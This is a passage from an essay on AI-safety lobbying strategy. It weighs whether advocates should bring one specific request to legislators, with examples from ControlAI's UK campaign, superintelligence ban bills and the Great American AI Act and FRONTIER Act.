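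Collecting signatures is also far from passing a law, as lgonza acknowledges. Of the campaigns compared, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, got furthest. It persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion in favour of binding climate legislation, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign had some 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of over 100 organisations behind it, whereas ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament.

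### A letter about liability

In June 2026 PauseAI UK had constituents make a similar ask. It wrote an open letter urging the prime minister to support a law that would make AI companies liable for damage their models cause. Its supporters asked their MPs for a meeting to discuss signing the letter, and PauseAI UK supplied a draft email and a policy briefing.

In *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK*, Michelle (2026) describes one of these meetings. She and two other constituents in Oxford expected about ten minutes with their MP, Anneliese Dodds, and got 45. Dodds sympathised with the idea of guard rails for AI, though her concerns often differed from Michelle's. She had not yet read the letter, so she did not commit to signing it, but she wanted to follow up. Sending the letter in advance would give an MP the chance to read it and answer yes or no at the meeting.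 Dodds may have been an easier audience than most, since ControlAI lists her as a supporter of its statement.

### From a statement to a ban

ControlAI meant the statement as a first step. García Martínez writes that once politicians understood the problem, the conversation could move on to policy, particularly prohibiting superintelligence for the foreseeable future. ControlAI's plan is to ask a politician first to sign the statement, then to speak publicly, and then to act in Parliament, so each meeting can keep to one ask while the asks become harder.

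Some supporters have done more than sign the statement. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one on an international moratorium. Des Browne (2026), a member of the Lords who had signed the statement, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and another supporter, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

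On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in the UK. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (Out-Law News) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter made two requests, to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Burnham had the power to do both. The government replied that it did not support the bill.

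ControlAI now puts a ban on superintelligent AI first. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition, as does its chief executive, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The 125 politicians who had signed by May asked for binding regulation, so it would be wrong to count them all as supporters of a ban.

Many may well support one. In May, 93 of the 125 sat in Westminster. If everyone who signed the September letter was among those 93, about three in four of the 93 went on to endorse the bill, though the true overlap is probably smaller. Still, Micheli's worry that offices stop at the first request they grant doesn't fit Sobel, who went from the statement to an amendment and then to a bill. He might have done all this anyway.

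Another supporter, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, planned to put both demands to the government in the Commons. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, expected him to speak on 26 October. On 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described the debate as forthcoming, so it had presumably been delayed.

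### Abroad, and in the next Congress

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in all the countries where it works. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Miotti and others testified at parliamentary committee hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress, and aides in more than 90 offices, over a similar period. ControlAI has not published a success rate for either country. A US figure would be especially useful because the ask there usually has to pass through a staffer.

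Advice from British lobbying is already reaching American volunteers. Alon Torres offers a printable kit for meetings with Congress, including a one-page card that outlines a 30-minute conversation and "the ask". The card credits its tips to "140+ congressional briefings", apparently a mistaken reference to García Martínez's 140 briefings in the UK. The kit's leave-behind document is four pages long, twice the length that most House chiefs of staff told the Congressional Management Foundation they found helpful.

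Americans who want a ban on superintelligence can now ask for a specific bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in 2026. It would create a cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until there are safety standards. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026), Sanders urges election candidates to "start talking about it now". Resistbot's petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, asks members of Congress to cosponsor the bill and vote for it.

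Both requests will soon be out of date, because bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and the next Congress begins in January 2027. Advocates who want to keep making this ask will first need the sponsors to reintroduce the bill. They can then ask other offices to cosponsor it under its new number, including those that had already agreed to cosponsor the old one.

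## Whether one request oversimplifies AI policy

Even a ban on superintelligence needs a definition of superintelligence, an agency to enforce it and a way to find out who is building what. A visitor can't cover all of that with one request in a half-hour meeting, so the one-ask rule may suit simpler issues, such as bus services, better than AI.

### Measures that depend on one another

One could argue that AI policy works only as a package, so asking for one piece is misleading. No AI policy group seems to have published this argument against the rule, but ControlAI's own proposals illustrate it well.

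In 2025 Orpheus, who had gone to Congress without an ask two years earlier, asked García Martínez in a forum comment what solutions ControlAI was proposing. She replied that it wanted an independent regulator and three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for models that take more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train
- a compute licence for cloud companies whose machines can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are
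- an application licence for developers whose products make a licensed model more capable

The regulator could also ban some kinds of AI, including superintelligence, AI that improves itself, and any system whose developer can't make a robust case that it is safe.

These parts depend on one another. A developer could ignore the training licence if nobody knew about the training run, and customer checks by cloud companies would help the regulator find out. The thresholds are related too. A cloud company exactly at the compute threshold would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold. Any single company that could do it faster would need a licence. But a developer who split the work among ten companies just below the compute threshold could finish in about four months, and none of the ten would have to check who the customer was. The developer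 would still need a training licence, though the regulator might never hear of the run. Without the application licence, a company could get approval for a modest model and then add tools that made it much more capable.

The campaign statement calls for binding regulation but contains none of this detail. ControlAI could fairly criticise a signatory who voted to leave everything voluntary, but it can't claim that everyone who signed supports licences, a new regulator, either threshold or any of the prohibitions.

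The best reply is that the rule applies to each meeting, so an adviser can spread a broader agenda over several. The adviser can ask for the signature, leave behind a page on licensing, and return three months later with an amendment. The Center for AI Policy kept a similar schedule, meeting most offices about once a quarter. Most politicians could not take in the whole package at once anyway. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly just used chatbots occasionally for basic tasks such as help with a speech. A reader who admitted having little experience with politicians commented under her report that civil servants advise making one key point, or at most two.

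This reply works for advocates who can expect a second meeting. A volunteer who sees a legislator once a year should pick a measure that would be useful by itself. Customer checks might qualify, since the government would learn who is buying large amounts of computing power even if no other part of the plan became law.

### Asking before anyone knows the answer

A concrete ask can also come too early. In the comments on Orpheus's LessWrong account of his 2023 meetings, readers argued about whether people in AI governance had anything to ask for. One said governance was supposed to be appealing because progress depended on carrying out ideas, not on more research. Another disagreed, saying that until recently people in governance had had "very few policy asks for government". A commenter also recalled someone who had been gaining influence in government but quit to do research because the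 field had no requests for them to make.

The commenters then discussed what had changed. One cited Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy and had published a list of tentative ideas for US policy that spring. This commenter took him to mean that researchers had finally learned enough to know which policies to ask for. Another attributed the change to ChatGPT and GPT-4, since officials had suddenly started asking for suggestions. A third doubted that the proposals had become much more concrete. Muehlhauser's list had entries such as "licensing" and "information security requirements", and this commenter wanted something closer to the text of a bill.

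If the experts were this unsure, a rule that requires a specific request could push advocates into choosing a policy before they have good reasons for it. A legislator who has publicly backed a particular threshold or kind of licence may then be reluctant to change position.

But offices want text they can react to. Staffers had asked Orpheus for draft legislation. A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 said that staffers get annoyed when visitors bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to think of the solution, and that they would rather receive a finished draft they can rewrite or throw away.

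Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* offers similar evidence from 2026. It quotes Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and hears from congressional aides whose only instruction is "my boss wants to do something on AI". An aide in that position would probably get more from a flawed draft than from a careful account of why the experts disagree.

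But an aide with so little direction may not notice the draft's flaws. If so, the draft becomes the office's position by default, and the office loses sight of the advocate's uncertainty. An advocate can reduce this risk by telling the office which parts are guesses, or by asking for a step that is useful whichever policy turns out to be right, such as a hearing. That gives the legislator a specific next step without requiring the advocate to know what the final law should contain.

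### What the lawmaker already knows

A reader commenting on García Martínez's account of her first 140 briefings warned against arriving from "the ivory tower with talking points" and ignoring what lawmakers can do. A second commenter, who used to work in policy, agreed that this was a likely way to fail. The second commenter added that, with so much uncertainty about AI, it can be a success if a lawmaker takes the risk of putting the subject on the agenda, even if the lawmaker doesn't go as far as the advocate would like.

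The standard ask would have been wrong for Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, in July 2026. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August he wanted to add language on containing AI systems, in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He hoped for a markup (a committee session to amend the bill) in September. Asking him in August to cosponsor the bill would have wasted the meeting, since he had already helped introduce it. A visitor who first asked what he was working on could have offered to help draft the new language.

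García Martínez largely answers this objection when she tells advocates to decide in advance what they care about most and what they would concede. Her example is carbon pricing, which a government can introduce through a tax or tradable permits. An advocate who thinks either could work can let the lawmaker choose, but one who thinks permits are fundamentally flawed can't. She compares this to constructing a building, where it would be foolish to lose the planning permit over a windowsill. ControlAI might be able to concede the exact number of operations in a threshold, but presumably not the requirement for a licence.

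García Martínez also learned from a colleague to make time for the person she was meeting. An MP once offered them coffee when their meeting was short and already late, and the queue was long. García Martínez declined, but her colleague accepted. The colleague later explained that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to want to sell something and leave. This advice fits the Congressional Management Foundation's emphasis on relationships.

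Lawmakers can also be wrong about what is possible, as some were about whether anyone would sign ControlAI's statement. García Martínez now asks how many people gave a piece of feedback, and she wants much more evidence before changing a core message than a minor one. The same approach seems sensible for asks. A legislator usually knows best which actions are open to them, so an advocate should readily change the action they request. But the legislator may know less than the advocate about whether AI is dangerous enough to need a law.

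### Easy to grant and easy to count

Micheli warned that an office given several requests may grant only the easiest. An advocate who makes one request can create the same problem by choosing an easy one. Suppose an advocate has 20 meetings. Asking for a signature might get ten acceptances, and asking for an amendment might get one. Counting acceptances would make the signature look ten times as good, though the amendment may well do more to change the law. Groups that report to donors have an obvious temptation to count whatever grows fastest, though this point about counting is an argument rather than a published criticism of any AI group.

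The requests that are easiest to agree to are also the ones that most people can interpret as they like. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Punchbowl News report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September 2026, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Nearly every member could agree to that and then vote for a different bill. An advocate who wants strict rules shouldn't be content to leave the details open, though a company that the law would regulate may be.

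State legislation gives some support to each side. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, compares state bills up to June 2026 with foreign rules and companies' voluntary policies. The most pro-regulatory bills made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. An advocate could conclude that modest asks get results. A critic could object that a law requiring what companies already do achieves very little, though that is probably too harsh, because a company can drop a voluntary policy that becomes expensive more easily than it can drop a legal duty. Still, counting the bills passed would not show whether a law changed companies' behaviour or only required what they were already doing.

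Defenders of the rule can reply that an easy ask can lead to a harder one, as ControlAI intended with its statement. A group can also count how many signatories have since spoken in a debate, questioned a minister or proposed an amendment. Those figures would grow more slowly than the list of supporters but would be more useful. Without them, the objection is hard to dismiss, because advocates who follow a rule of asking for something the office can easily do will tend to ask for small things.

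### A draft of 269 pages

The Great American AI Act is a good test of whether one request oversimplifies AI policy because the bill is so large. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists 45 sections after the title, 22 of them on education and the workforce. Other sections would increase fines for fraud and order a review of liquid cooling in data centres.

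Only a few sections of the draft are central to AI safety. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk (Section 111) and hire independent auditors to check it (Section 112). The draft would also preempt, or override, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years (Section 121). The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also identifies transparency, audits and preemption as the key provisions.

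Suppose first that an advocate had asked an office that June to "support the Great American AI Act". The draft had no bill number, and nobody could cosponsor it yet. A member who said yes would only have been expressing general approval of 45 sections, some of which the member had probably not read. Anyone with mixed views would also have found the request hard to answer. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws.

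A request about one provision works better. The week the draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". As a co-author, she was well placed to press for changes to that provision. An advocate meeting a different office could have asked the member to tell the draft's authors that Section 121 should be removed. The authors were inviting this sort of response. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the draft, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), "I really want to hear how the people affected feel about it."

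The provisions are still linked. The audits in Section 112 depend on the plans in Section 111, which auditors would check, and on the federal centre that Section 102 would establish to license the auditors. Preemption, in Section 121, may also have been needed to win support for the audits. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the draft because she wanted one national standard instead of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Removing Section 121 might have lost her vote and others like it, and the audits might then have failed too. An advocate has to know this before choosing the ask and should be ready to discuss it, but the staffer still has only one request to write down.

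Seven weeks later the authors introduced a narrower bill, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes as part of the broader framework. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had worried about the first draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser welcomes the new bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing after "substantial engagement and feedback". This doesn't show which meetings or advertisements led to the changes, but specific complaints did come before specific changes. Advocates could now make the standard ask, because the FRONTIER Act had a number, H.R. 9925, and five original cosponsors, as *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports.

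A third advocate might have asked for nothing and offered to explain how an AI audit works. Many offices need this kind of help. According to Transformer, AI companies fill the gap in Congress's technical knowledge with their own briefings. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them. Congress once had its own source of neutral briefings, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says legislators would benefit from a broker who helps them understand "what they're not being told".

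Briefings without a campaigner's ask raised cosponsorship in Zelizer's experiment, but a legislative staffer gave them. An advocacy group that offers a neutral briefing still has a view about Section 121, and a careful staffer will wonder what that view is. It is more honest for the group to state its ask than to leave it out, and doing so helps the staffer judge the rest of the briefing.

An office that has just begun to think about AI may need an explanation at the first meeting and the request at the second. By June 2026, Trahan's office had spent months on the draft, so it needed to hear which provision the visitor wanted changed.
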